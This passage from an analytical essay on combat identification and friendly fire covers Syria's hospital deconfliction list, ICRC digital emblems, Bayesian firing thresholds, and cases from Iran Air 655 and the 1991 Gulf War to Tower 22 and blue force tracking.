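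Authentication solves the problem only if everyone who should receive the reply can share a secret. An air force can give its keys to its own radar stations and keep them from the enemy. A hospital in a war zone cannot withhold its keys in this way, because the people who might otherwise bomb it are the ones who most need to recognise it.

### Hospital coordinates in Syria

In 2014 the United Nations humanitarian office, OCHA, set up a "deconfliction" system to help armed forces in Syria avoid hitting hospitals, schools and aid sites by telling them where these were. Aid organisations chose whether to take part, and OCHA forwarded their coordinates to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition without checking them. OCHA did not send the coordinates to armed opposition groups, or directly to the Syrian government, because it expected Russia to pass them on to the government.

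Some of the listed sites came under attack. In August 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced a board of inquiry to investigate seven incidents in northwest Syria. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, a human rights organisation, understood its purpose as finding out what had gone wrong with the system and why hospitals and schools came under attack after aid groups had reported their locations. Hamza, in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, reproduces the Board's findings on four of the incidents:

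| Site | Who received the coordinates | What happened in 2019 | Likely attacker, in the Board's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre | Russia, January 2019 | Explosion about 15 metres away on 3 May | Syrian government ("highly probable") |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre | Russia, March 2018 | Damage during an offensive, most probably on 1 and 7 May | Syrian government and its allies ("plausible") |
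| Nayrab refugee camp | US-led coalition and Turkey, April 2018 | Projectiles killed 11 people on 14 May | Armed opposition groups or the militant group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham ("probable") |
| Ariha child-protection centre | Russia, September 2018 | Airstrike 2 or 3 metres away on 28 July | Syrian government, its allies or both ("highly probable") |

The Board found that the coordinates for the two health centres and the child-protection centre were accurate, so mistakes on the list do not explain those attacks. The Syrian government had previously said that armed groups had taken over the facilities, according to the BBC's *Syria War*. The Board received nothing to support this claim about Rakaya and found that the centre there was providing health care at the time. Guterres said that the parties to the war had failed in their legal obligation to avoid attacking such sites, according to UN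 News (2020).

The Board could not establish conclusively who had carried out any of the four attacks. The Garden Island reported that the Syrian government had not responded to repeated requests to let the investigators visit.

The findings also do not establish whether anyone used the list to choose targets. An attacker might have used the coordinates to find a site, known the site was listed and attacked it anyway, aimed at something else nearby, or never seen the list. The Board could not determine whether the Syrian government had received the information. At Nayrab, it had no sign that the opposition groups it suspected had received it.

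An attacker would also have needed the list much less than a Mosquito crew needed Perfectos. A night fighter is hard to find in the dark, but the Rakaya health centre stood in the middle of a village, about 50 metres from the main road. Physicians for Human Rights, which criticised the inquiry as grossly inadequate, corroborated 595 attacks on at least 350 health facilities between March 2011 and February 2020. It considers the bombing of hospitals a deliberate strategy of the Syrian and Russian governments. A force with that strategy might have wanted a list of hospitals, but it could have found many of them without one.

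Better evidence would come from comparing how often attackers hit listed and unlisted facilities of the same kind in the same area. The seven incidents don't allow that comparison because the Board looked only at places that had been attacked.

The Board found that users had lost trust in the system. Aid organisations had become sceptical, partly because OCHA had not shared the information consistently and partly because several listed sites had been hit. Some also wrongly believed that the list replaced the protection humanitarian law already gave them. The Board suggested calling the system a "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism" instead. It recommended that OCHA notify every party directly, including the Syrian government, and ask each one to acknowledge receipt. An aid organisation could ask OCHA to withhold its details from a particular party for security reasons. Wider notification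 makes it harder for an attacker to claim it didn't know about a site, but it also gives more parties the coordinates.

### A red cross for computers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is working on a similar problem with computers, since a red cross on a hospital's roof does not mark the server that holds the patients' records. In *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), both ICRC advisers, describe a project to give such systems a digital mark that software can read and verify. They stress that the emblem is not a cybersecurity tool. Like the painted cross, it signals to an attacker that the law protects the target but does not stop an attack.

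A digital emblem takes the opposite approach to a Mode 4 transponder, which checks who is asking. The owner of a computer with an emblem should not even notice that somebody has checked for it. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, explains that armed forces planning a cyber attack will look for an emblem only if doing so does not warn the target. If the owner could detect the checks, the emblem would also work as an intrusion alarm, and people with no right to protection would have a reason to misuse it.

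Attackers must also be confident that a target cannot fake its protection. Owners will therefore need authorisation from a state or another competent body, although no central organisation will control who uses the emblem. The draft, to which D'Cunha contributed, requires a way to handle stolen cryptographic keys. It also warns that somebody might copy an emblem and reuse it after its owner has removed it.

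Fainchtein and colleagues accept that displaying an emblem can make an attack more likely. They want each owner to be able to weigh that risk and remove the emblem without leaving evidence that it was ever there. An expired emblem would not be enough because it would still identify the computer as a hospital's. The owner would face much the same choice as the German crews, because removing the emblem gives an attacker who respects the law less reason to spare the system.

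Secrecy also makes violations harder to prove. After an attack, a hospital might want to show that its emblem was visible at the time, or that the attacker had retrieved or even verified it. But if the check was undetectable, the hospital cannot prove that a particular attacker looked. The attacker could keep its own record, but it would have little reason to produce one that incriminated it. Removing every trace of an emblem could also destroy the evidence that it had been on display.

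The project has political support but no finished standard. In October 2024 an international conference of governments and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue consulting on it. Ermert's *DIEM* reports that a disagreement over how many kinds of organisation should benefit delayed the technical work soon afterwards. The IETF working group began in July 2025. It planned a final round of comments on the requirements by the end of that November, according to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, but the requirements were still a draft in July 2026. The UN's telecommunications agency started two technical reports on digital emblems in December 2025, according to ITU-T's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items*. Once the standards are ready, the ICRC plans to work with governments to add the emblem to humanitarian law by amending an existing treaty or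 adopting new provisions.

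## What a missing reply means

A gunner who queries an aircraft and gets no answer seldom has time to find out why. Whether he should fire depends on how likely the aircraft is to be an enemy and how bad each of his two possible mistakes would be.

### The threshold for firing

Let *p* be the probability that the target is an enemy, C_f the cost of hitting a friend, and C_m the cost of sparing an enemy. If the gunner fires, he makes a mistake only when the target is a friend, so his expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_f. If he holds fire, he makes a mistake only when it is an enemy, so his expected cost is *p* × C_m. Firing has the lower expected cost when

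(1 − *p*) × C_f < *p* × C_m,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

The threshold for firing depends only on how bad hitting a friend is relative to sparing an enemy. If hitting a friend is nine times as bad, the gunner should fire only when *p*, the probability that the target is an enemy, is above 0.9. If sparing an enemy is nine times as bad, he should fire whenever *p* is above 0.1. Fighters defending a wide area, with more defences behind them, are closer to the first case, and the defenders of an aircraft carrier are closer to the second. Both thresholds are illustrative.

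### How much silence proves

Suppose friendly aircraft answer a query 95 percent of the time, and enemy aircraft answer 1 percent of the time by copying or guessing a valid reply. If half of 1,000 aircraft are enemies, 495 enemies and 25 friends will stay silent. The probability that a silent aircraft is an enemy is 495/520, or about 0.95.

Now suppose that only 2 percent of the aircraft are enemies. About 20 enemies will stay silent, but so will 49 of the 980 friends, and the probability that a silent aircraft is an enemy drops to about 0.29. The transponders work exactly as well as before. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives both results. If *e* is the share of enemies among all the aircraft, then

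P(enemy, given silence) = 0.99*e* / (0.99*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*)).

When there are few enemies, the area defenders should hold fire because 0.29 is below their threshold of 0.9, but the carrier's defenders should fire because it is above their threshold of 0.1. The carrier's defenders will then shoot down 49 friends along with the 20 enemies.

The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point without the arithmetic. When the United States dominates the sky, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so its failure to reply will probably not justify firing. A missing reply is some evidence of an enemy if enemies fail to reply more often than friends, though the agency wrote that it is not "positive evidence." In this example, enemies fail to reply about 20 times as often, but friends outnumber them 49 to 1, so an aircraft that doesn't reply is still more likely to be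 friendly.

### What a better transponder changes

Suppose friends now answer 99.9 percent of the time. If 2 percent of the aircraft are enemies, about 20 enemies and one friend will be silent out of every 1,000 aircraft, so the probability that a silent aircraft is an enemy is about 0.95. That is above the area defenders' threshold, so they should now fire too.

| Enemies among the aircraft | Friends that answer | Chance that a silent aircraft is an enemy | Friends shot down by area defence, per 1,000 aircraft | Friends shot down by carrier defence, per 1,000 aircraft |
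|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.95 | 25 | 25 |
| 2% | 95% | 0.29 | 0 (holds fire) | 49 |
| 2% | 99.9% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The area defenders shot down no friendly aircraft when the transponders were worse, but now they shoot down about one per 1,000 aircraft. A better way of identifying friends makes a missing reply stronger evidence of an enemy, which can give defenders a reason to attack. A pilot whose transponder fails is therefore safer in a force where transponders often fail than in one where they almost never do.

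With these numbers, the area defenders should start firing at silent aircraft once friends answer more than about 99.8 percent of the time. At that point, the number of friends they shoot down jumps from zero to about two per 1,000 aircraft, then falls towards zero as the transponders improve further.

The better transponder may still be worth having. A threshold of 0.9 treats shooting down one friend as nine times as bad as sparing one enemy, so a spared enemy counts as 1 unit of harm and a friend shot down counts as 9. With the old transponders, the area defenders spared all 20 enemies, which is 20 units of harm. With the new ones, they shoot down one friend and spare almost no enemies, which is about 9 units. The carrier's defenders gain even more, since they now shoot down one friend instead of 49.

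But these gains depend on the defenders knowing how often friends answer. Suppose the figure of 99.9 percent comes from peacetime trials, and in battle the rate is 95 percent because of damage, expired keys and pilots who have switched off their transponders. Defenders who trust the trials will fire at every silent aircraft and shoot down 49 friends. On the same scale, that is a loss of about 441, compared with 20 for holding fire. Failures can also come in groups, since one wrong key can silence a whole squadron.

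The example also leaves out neutral aircraft. An airliner has no key for an encrypted military challenge, so it never gives the right answer, however good military transponders become. If 10 of the 1,000 aircraft are airliners, 970 are friends with the better transponder and 20 are enemies, the probability that a silent aircraft is an enemy is only about 0.64, and the area defenders should hold fire again. If they forget about the airliners, they will still calculate 0.95 and shoot down all ten.

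### Danger and strictness

A Pentagon diagram reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment shows roughly how the threshold moves. It plots the shooter's estimate of how likely the target is to be an enemy (vertical axis) against how much danger he feels he is in (horizontal axis). A shooter who feels safe fires only when he is almost certain the target is an enemy, while one who feels in grave danger fires unless he is almost certain it is a friend. The line between "fire" and "don't fire" therefore slopes downwards, just as the threshold falls when C_m grows.

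The diagram shows what shooters perceive, which may be wrong. A frightened tank crew may also set its threshold for firing lower than its commander would like, because sparing an enemy puts the crew itself in danger, while hitting a friend harms someone else.

Danger can also raise the shooter's estimate of *p*. In air-defence exercises, gunners who had just come under simulated attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. This is reasonable up to a point, since a raid is evidence that enemies are nearby. But on 11 July 1943, after two days of German air attacks off Sicily, American gunners fired on 144 of their own transport aircraft, which were carrying 2,000 paratroopers. The transports were following an agreed corridor and showing the correct amber recognition lights, but the gunners destroyed 23 of them. Some units had never received the warning that the transports were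 coming, but the U.S. Naval Institute article argues that the gunners would probably have fired anyway.

A second diagram plots total casualties against the strictness of measures to prevent friendly fire. The curve is U-shaped, because measures that are too strict cause more deaths than they prevent. The Office of Technology Assessment gave no numbers for the curve.

The firing threshold is one measure of strictness, and the formula gives the threshold at the bottom of the U. Raising the threshold slightly from a value *t* changes the decision only for targets whose probability of being an enemy is about *t*. Sparing such a target avoids an expected loss of (1 − *t*) × C_f but adds an expected loss of *t* × C_m. Raising the threshold is worthwhile until the two are equal, at *t* = C_f / (C_f + C_m). This is the lowest point of the casualty curve only if C_f and C_m are both measured in casualties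 on the commander's own side.

An infantry officer who served in Vietnam described such a trade-off to the military historian Charles Schrader. He would accept up to 5 percent casualties from his own artillery during an assault, because he expected the enemy to inflict another 5 percent if suppressed by that fire and 15 percent if not.

Friendly fire also damages trust and makes units hesitant, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought it did far more harm to morale than a similar loss to enemy fire. Adding that harm to C_f raises the threshold above what the casualty curve implies. The agency also noted that many American crews who hit their own side in the Gulf War were in no immediate danger, since their weapons and sensors outranged Iraq's. More cautious rules might therefore have reduced total US casualties. But the agency acknowledged that if American forces had fought each battle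 more slowly, their plan to surround the Iraqi army might have failed, so the harm from sparing an enemy can extend to the rest of the campaign.

### Patriot batteries in 1991

Commanders can also change *p* by controlling who flies where. If they keep all friendly aircraft out of a strip of sky, missile crews can treat anything that enters it as hostile. Friendly aircraft cross through undefended corridors, which have to move often because an enemy can watch where the aircraft fly and follow the same route.

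The Army's Patriot missile made this arrangement difficult. Its range was so long that, in Europe at least, it would have left very little airspace for fighters alone. In joint operations the Air Force usually set the Patriots' rules of engagement, and it wanted positive identification of an enemy before a battery fired. The batteries could not make that identification themselves and had to wait for higher headquarters to send it over data networks that a large battle could overload.

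During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews fired at Iraqi Scud missiles but had a permanent order not to fire at aircraft. Friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's air-defence areas many times, and no ground-based weapon shot one down. The Patriots also did almost nothing to defend against Iraqi aircraft.

This is the far right of the casualty curve, where the threshold is so high that no evidence available to the crew can meet it. Such a high threshold did little harm in 1991 because the coalition had quickly won control of the air. Even so, some people alleged that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon was not certain what had happened, but believed a surface-to-air missile had destroyed the jet.

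The Patriots' clean record is also weak evidence that their crews could tell friend from enemy, since the crews never had to act on that judgment. Patriots did fire at aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and one destroyed the RAF Tornado with the faulty IFF.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The captain of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, William Rogers, made his decision under much looser rules. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate *Stark* with missiles and killed 37 sailors. Revised rules for the Persian Gulf then stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. On 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when an Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), notes that the ship had crossed into Iranian waters to pursue the boats.

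The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's recordings to reconstruct what happened. A crew member first labelled the aircraft as unknown and assumed to be an enemy. The airliner's transponder sent a civilian Mode 3 code until the missiles hit. But the sailor in charge of identification also saw a Mode 2 reply, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

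This reply almost certainly came from somewhere other than the airliner. When the sailor selected an aircraft on his screen, his equipment displayed replies from the area around it, but that area did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move the area for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still picking up replies from near the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The reply appeared only briefly, but the sailor announced an F-14, and the airliner kept that label.

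Senior officers disagreed about how much this mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not think it was critical. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. In the formula, the label raised *p* when it was already above the captain's threshold. The genuine civilian code could not lower *p* by much, because US crews had also seen Iranian military aircraft use civilian codes.

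General George Crist, head of US Central Command, described a larger effect, in which several key crew members were convinced they were facing a fighter once they had heard the F-14 report. One repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recordings show that it climbed throughout. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Cox explains the reported descent differently. He says the computer had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a US Navy jet that was descending far away, and the captain asked about the old number. Either way, the captain received bad information, and Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

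David Carlson, captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles (33 kilometres) away, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. But it was climbing and gave off no fighter radar signals, and he decided it was not a threat. According to Cox, he took it for an airliner but did not tell *Vincennes*, because he assumed the cruiser's more advanced radar gave her crew better information. So the evidence allowed a much lower estimate of *p*. Carlson was also in less danger, since the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

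*Vincennes* sent ten radio warnings, seven on a military distress frequency and three on the international one, and the airliner answered none. Rogers counted this silence as a sign of hostility. But the pilot was busy with take-off and two air traffic control centres, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the international distress frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. Some were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them could easily have thought they were for another aircraft.

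If an airliner is about as likely as an attacker to ignore a warning, silence should hardly change *p*. The Navy had little experience of how airliners respond to warnings. In the month before the shootdown, its ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He first proposed firing when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about 10 miles away. *Vincennes* then fired two missiles at the aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he had, and recommended no disciplinary action.

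Counting only lives does not clearly favour a low threshold. If holding fire against an attacker would mean 37 deaths, as on *Stark*, and shooting down an airliner would mean 290, the threshold is 290 / (290 + 37), or about 0.89. If the attack would kill 400 sailors, the threshold is about 0.42. A captain may reasonably give extra weight to his own crew, and Rogers's radar could not show him how large the aircraft was. But a threshold that makes sense on the open ocean, where a mistaken shot might kill a two-man fighter crew, can be far too low in a region with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Fogarty found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had been designed mainly for the open ocean.

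One of his proposals shows how a new sign of innocence can put those without it at greater risk. He wanted to tell Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf was harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Small aircraft and helicopters that couldn't fly that high would have to announce themselves by radio. An airliner could have met the height rule without hearing any warning, but every large aircraft flying lower would have become more suspect. Flight 655, on its short trip to Dubai, had clearance to climb only to 14,000 feet. Crist rejected the proposal, saying that the international civil aviation body was already dealing with the issues.

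### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported that, according to two unnamed US officials, the base might have mistaken the enemy drone for an American one that was returning at the same time.

Later findings do not support that explanation. Within about a week, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* that, according to an initial military assessment, the base had probably missed the drone because it flew so low. The assessment also found that the base had no air-defence system that could have shot it down.

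The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, found that the radar had shown an unknown object approaching about four minutes before the explosion. The watch team and a powerful surveillance camera were following the American drone as it landed, and the attackers may have timed the strike for that moment. Investigators blamed the team's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Team members said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

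So the friendly drone mattered mainly as a distraction. Nobody identified the object on the radar, and a correct identification would not have let the team shoot it down, because the base had only electronic equipment for disabling or diverting drones. Four months earlier, the Army command for the region had refused the base's request for a system that could destroy them.

The team could still have told everyone to take cover. The same formula applies to an alarm, with the harm from a false alarm in place of C_f and the extra harm from an attack without warning in place of C_m. If that extra harm is 100 times as bad as waking the base for nothing, the team should sound the alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 percent. About 90 minutes before the strike, the base had received an intelligence report that militias were discussing an attack on US forces in the area. An unknown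 object flying towards the base was therefore a good reason to wake people, even if it fell far short of justifying a missile launch.

The base's radars could not distinguish drones from other objects. If the alarm had sounded for every unknown object, birds might have sent 350 people to the bunkers several times a night. After enough false alarms, some people would probably have stopped going.

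## From a reason to hold fire to a reason to shoot

Over North Vietnam, American fighter crews usually had to see an aircraft before they fired, even though their radar-guided missiles could reach much farther than they could see. This limit existed to protect friendly aircraft. By 1991, identification had improved enough that some crews over Iraq could shoot at an aircraft they had never seen, because other evidence showed that it was an enemy.

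### Missiles that outranged their crews' eyesight

*Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion 2015), a study for the think tank CSBA, traces the problem to assumptions that designers made in the late 1950s. They expected controllers to guide American fighters toward Soviet bombers flying high and straight, and everyone to know roughly where the other friendly aircraft were. But over North Vietnam, a few MiGs might be flying among hundreds of American aircraft, so an aircraft that did not answer an IFF query was more likely to be American.

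Accounts differ on how far formal rules kept crews from firing. Correll's *Against the MiGs in Vietnam* (2019) describes visual identification as a requirement. Stillion thinks crews were already very reluctant to fire at aircraft they couldn't identify, and that the rules reinforced this reluctance at some times and places. General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force from 1966 to 1968, complained that his side had given up the advantage of detecting a MiG 30 to 35 miles away.

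Flying closer to look could also spoil the shot, because missiles have a minimum range. An Air Force report from the period found that several times, crews were already outside the missile's launch limits when they recognised the MiG. They then had to fight a smaller, more agile aircraft at close quarters, and the early F-4 Phantoms had no gun.

But the missiles were so poor that dropping the rule might have gained little. Tests before the war had suggested that the Sparrow would bring down its target 71 percent of the time, but its success rate between 1965 and 1968 was 8 percent. Higby (2005), in *Promise and Reality*, a paper for the US Air War College, counts 61 shots from beyond visual range in Vietnam and two kills, a success rate of 3 percent. By the same figures, crews who fired radar-guided missiles at targets within visual range succeeded about 10 percent of the time. Higby also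 notes a slight possibility that one of the two long-range kills was an American Phantom.

To identify MiGs from farther away, the Air Force first used Combat Tree, which picked up replies from the MiGs' own transponders. It also mounted a stabilised telescope with a television camera on the wing of later Phantoms. Crews could point the telescope at a target using the radar and recognise a fighter at 10 nautical miles (19 kilometres) or more, and a large aircraft at 50 to 80 nautical miles (93 to 148 kilometres).

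### Watching the runway and listening to the engine

Fighters defending a wide area hold fire until they have positive evidence of an enemy. A device that identifies only friends therefore gives them little help, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out.

One simple piece of evidence is where an aircraft took off. In 1991 the US Air Force kept E-3 Sentry radar aircraft circling at three places over Saudi Arabia and one over Turkey. An E-3 could detect a low-flying aircraft about 225 nautical miles (415 kilometres) away. Together, the four could detect aircraft starting their take-off run at about three-quarters of Iraq's air bases. Each E-3 carried 13 to 19 controllers and other specialists to pass this information to fighters by radio, whereas its predecessor in Vietnam generally had five.

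This evidence is only as reliable as the track that connects the aircraft to the runway. If an enemy flies close to a friendly aircraft, the radar may show them as one object, and it may lose an aircraft behind a mountain. When a clear echo reappears, the operators can't tell from the radar which airfield the aircraft came from.

A fighter's own radar can sometimes recognise the engine of the aircraft ahead. Soon after the invention of radar, operators noticed that propellers gave an echo a characteristic flutter. The modern version, called jet engine modulation, works as follows:

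1. The fighter's radar sends radio waves towards the aircraft, and some of them enter its engine intakes.
2. The waves bounce off the spinning blades of the fan or compressor inside.
3. Because the blades are moving, they slightly shift the frequency of the waves they reflect. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes an approaching siren sound higher.
4. The radar receives these weak, shifted echoes along with the strong echo from the rest of the aircraft.
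5. A computer compares the pattern with a library of known engines.

The pattern depends partly on the number of blades. If a rotor with *N* blades turns *f* times a second, blades pass a fixed point *N* × *f* times a second. For example, 30 blades at 200 turns a second would give 6,000 passes a second. The pilot can change *f* with the throttle, but not *N*. If the radar can pick out two rotors on the same shaft, the ratio of their blade-passing rates depends only on their numbers of blades.

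The method works only from angles that give the radar a view of the engine blades. It also identifies only the engine, and very different aircraft can share an engine type, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport do. Engine modulation should at least separate fighters from transports, because transports have larger, slower fans.

### The rules of 1991

Coalition pilots in the Gulf War could fire at any aircraft that an E-3 crew had declared hostile, according to Stillion. Without such a declaration, they needed two independent sources of identification. Only the F-15C fighter could meet this requirement by itself, because it had both engine recognition and an IFF interrogator. In Higby's stricter account, only US Air Force F-15Cs were allowed to shoot from beyond visual range, and only after someone had established that no friendly aircraft were in the area.

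A missing IFF reply was too weak to justify firing by itself, but it could apparently serve as one of the two pieces of evidence needed to fire. A few days into the war, the coalition flew almost 800 combat sorties over Iraq in a day, and Iraq flew 25. If 5 percent of the coalition aircraft and 99 percent of the Iraqi ones failed to reply, about 40 friends and 25 enemies would be silent, so a second source would be needed to tell them apart. If engine recognition then reported an enemy type for 90 percent of those enemies and, by mistake, for 1 percent of those friends, about 22 enemies and 0.4 friends would fail both checks. An aircraft that failed both would be an enemy about 98 percent of the time.

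The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, which isn't true for every aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume V* (1993), credits coalition pilots with eight victories over Iraqi Mirage F1s and also records sorties by French, Kuwaiti and Qatari Mirage F1s on the coalition side. If one of the coalition jets had a broken transponder, the second check would have added nothing, because the jet's engine would have looked like an Iraqi one. Its crew would have depended on an E-3 or on someone who knew the flight plan.

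E-3 crews seem to have made most of the identifications. In 27 of the 33 engagements in which coalition pilots shot down Iraqi aeroplanes, E-3 crews identified the target before the fighters detected it. On average, the target was then more than 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) from the fighters, whose own radars detected it at about 42 nautical miles.

### How many kills were really at long range

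Writers often say that 16 of the coalition's 38 air-to-air kills came from beyond visual range. The Air Force's table supports the total of 38. It lists 41 kills, three of which happened in March 1991, after the ceasefire. The other 38 were 33 aeroplanes and five helicopters.

The figure of 16 long-range kills is harder to confirm. Higby started with 41 aircraft and subtracted the 24 that pilots had visually identified and one that flew into the ground. But at night a pilot may not see an aircraft even when it is close. Higby also found the wording in another volume of the Air Force survey ambiguous. It could mean that pilots fired 16 times from long range, missed, and then shot the aircraft down at closer range. He was certain of only five long-range kills: three at 13 nautical miles, and two at night, at 16 and 8.5 nautical miles.

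| What the count includes | Long-range kills | All kills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes shot down during the war (Stillion) | 16 | 33 | 48% |
| Helicopters as well (the usual figure) | 16 | 38 | 42% |
| Kills after the ceasefire as well (Higby) | up to 16 | 41 | 39% |
| Only the long-range kills Higby considered certain | 5 | 41 | 12% |

Stillion's figure of 16 is better supported than one reached by subtraction, because he used detailed interviews with the pilots. In these engagements the pilots launched at an average range of 10 nautical miles (19 kilometres), and 22 of their 28 Sparrows hit the target or its debris. However, his summary mentions only 16 engagements beyond visual range and 13 within it, which leaves four of the 33 unaccounted for. A fair reading of the two studies is that at least five of the kills, and probably about 16, were long-range.

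Knowing what evidence each pilot had when he fired would help. According to its introduction, the Air Force's table lists the identification systems used, but the published version has no such column. It does show that F-15Cs made 31 of the 33 kills against aeroplanes. This could be because which pilots could shoot depended on their identification equipment, or because F-15Cs flew most of the patrols where Iraqi fighters appeared.

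Identification had improved since Vietnam, but the missiles had also become more reliable, and Higby adds that Iraqi pilots took no evasive action when a radar locked on to them. He concluded that long-range combat worked best where it was least needed, since the E-3s could circle undisturbed only because Iraq had no chance of controlling the air. In January 1999, American fighters fired six radar-guided missiles at two Iraqi MiG-25s, and all six missed.

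### What a count of 1,467 victories can show

Stillion sees the Gulf War as part of a longer trend, in which missiles replaced guns and long-range missiles then replaced shorter-range ones. To trace it, he used lists of air victories from the Air Combat Information Group, a private research group. CSBA merged the lists, checked them for duplicates and inconsistencies, and compared them with official records where it could. It left out helicopters, civilian aircraft and "probable" kills. The database covers 1,467 victories between 1965 and 2013 and records the date, the victor's nationality, the weapon and the type of aircraft shot down for each.

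These figures are pilots' claims, which overstate the number of aircraft shot down. During the Battle of France in May 1940, British fighter pilots claimed 499 German aircraft, but German records show only 299 lost to the British and French combined. Over seven months of the Korean War, American F-86 pilots claimed 45 Soviet MiG-15s but shot down 19, while the Soviet pilots claimed 37 F-86s but shot down 14. Pilots rarely watch an aircraft they have hit all the way to the ground, because another enemy may be behind them. Stillion accepts that the true total may be less than half of what his database shows, but argues that the share of victories credited to each weapon should still be about right.

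That holds only if pilots exaggerated by a similar amount with every weapon. The database attributes more than 200 kills to guns in the 1970s and 26 in the 1980s, a drop so steep that even a large error probably wouldn't account for it.

The evidence for a trend towards long-range combat is weaker. The database sorts kills by type of missile but does not record the distance to the target, and a missile built for long range can also hit something nearby. Higby found that in four Cold War conflicts, 69 of the 73 kills with radar-guided missiles took place within visual range. The database also has only 59 victories after 1989, and more than half of them come from the Gulf War, which was short and very unequal.

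Higby's history is incomplete too. He counts only four long-range kills before 1991, but he leaves out the Iran–Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 because he found no reliable data. Stillion includes it, and his database credits Iranian F-14 crews with 62 kills using the Phoenix, a missile with a range of more than 100 nautical miles. Stillion admits that the books on that war repeat some unlikely stories. If even a tenth of those Phoenix kills were real and at long range, Higby's total would more than double.

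### What a force can do once it knows

At the Battle of Empress Augusta Bay in November 1943, the commander of the US cruiser *Montpelier* received orders to fire at a ship in the dark. He wasn't sure whose it was, so he deliberately missed with the first salvo and listened to the radio for two minutes. He heard no protest and began firing to hit. The target was the American destroyer *Spence*, whose radio calls stopped the shooting before it did any damage. If the ship had been Japanese, the delay would have given it two minutes to escape or shoot back.

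Reliable identification removes delays like this and can let a force fire from farther away. The Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1993 that better knowledge of where everyone is would also allow faster attacks and closer coordination between units. At the time, the US Army and Air Force were testing whether missile batteries and fighters, which were usually kept apart, could work in the same airspace if each battery received the identity of its targets.

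An identification device mainly serves to prevent friendly fire, while better radios and navigation also help a force to fight. The agency therefore concluded that Congress, when comparing the two, should count only part of the cost of radios and navigation as spending on safety. Counting all of it would make the identification device look like better value than it was.

Official language has also shifted from preventing friendly fire to supporting decisions about whether to shoot. In 1993 the agency was responding to a House Armed Services Committee request for ways to reduce friendly-fire deaths. By 2002 Britain's National Audit Office listed more effective fighting as a second purpose of combat identification. The Pentagon's 2021 definition includes neither purpose and refers only to an "engagement decision", which could be either to fire or to hold fire.

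These documents had different purposes, so the change in wording is weak evidence of a change in aims. A reply to a question about friendly fire will naturally discuss friendly fire, and a dictionary is meant to cover every use. The broader idea is also older than 1993, since an American field manual from 1943 described telling friend from foe as the first requirement in warfare.

### Maps that show your own side

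On land, friendly-force tracking ("blue force tracking" in the US military) provided the same combination of safety and speed. Each equipped vehicle works out its position by satellite navigation and sends it over a network, and the other vehicles display it on a digital map. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004) reports that General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the technology "critical" to the fast-moving 2003 ground campaign in Iraq.

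On the fourth day of the invasion, American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a company of US Marines. A Marine controller had called in the strikes because he wrongly believed that no friendly unit was farther north than his own. Such a map, if up to date, could have shown him the company's position before anyone had to recognise a vehicle from the air.

But the maps were often out of date. Troops saw their own position update within 10 to 15 seconds, but the positions of other friendly forces took several minutes to update. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres in three minutes, so the faster a force advances, the less reliable its map becomes. US forces also used up to nine tracking systems, many of which could not exchange data. Fast-moving Marines often outran the radio towers that their tracking system relied on.

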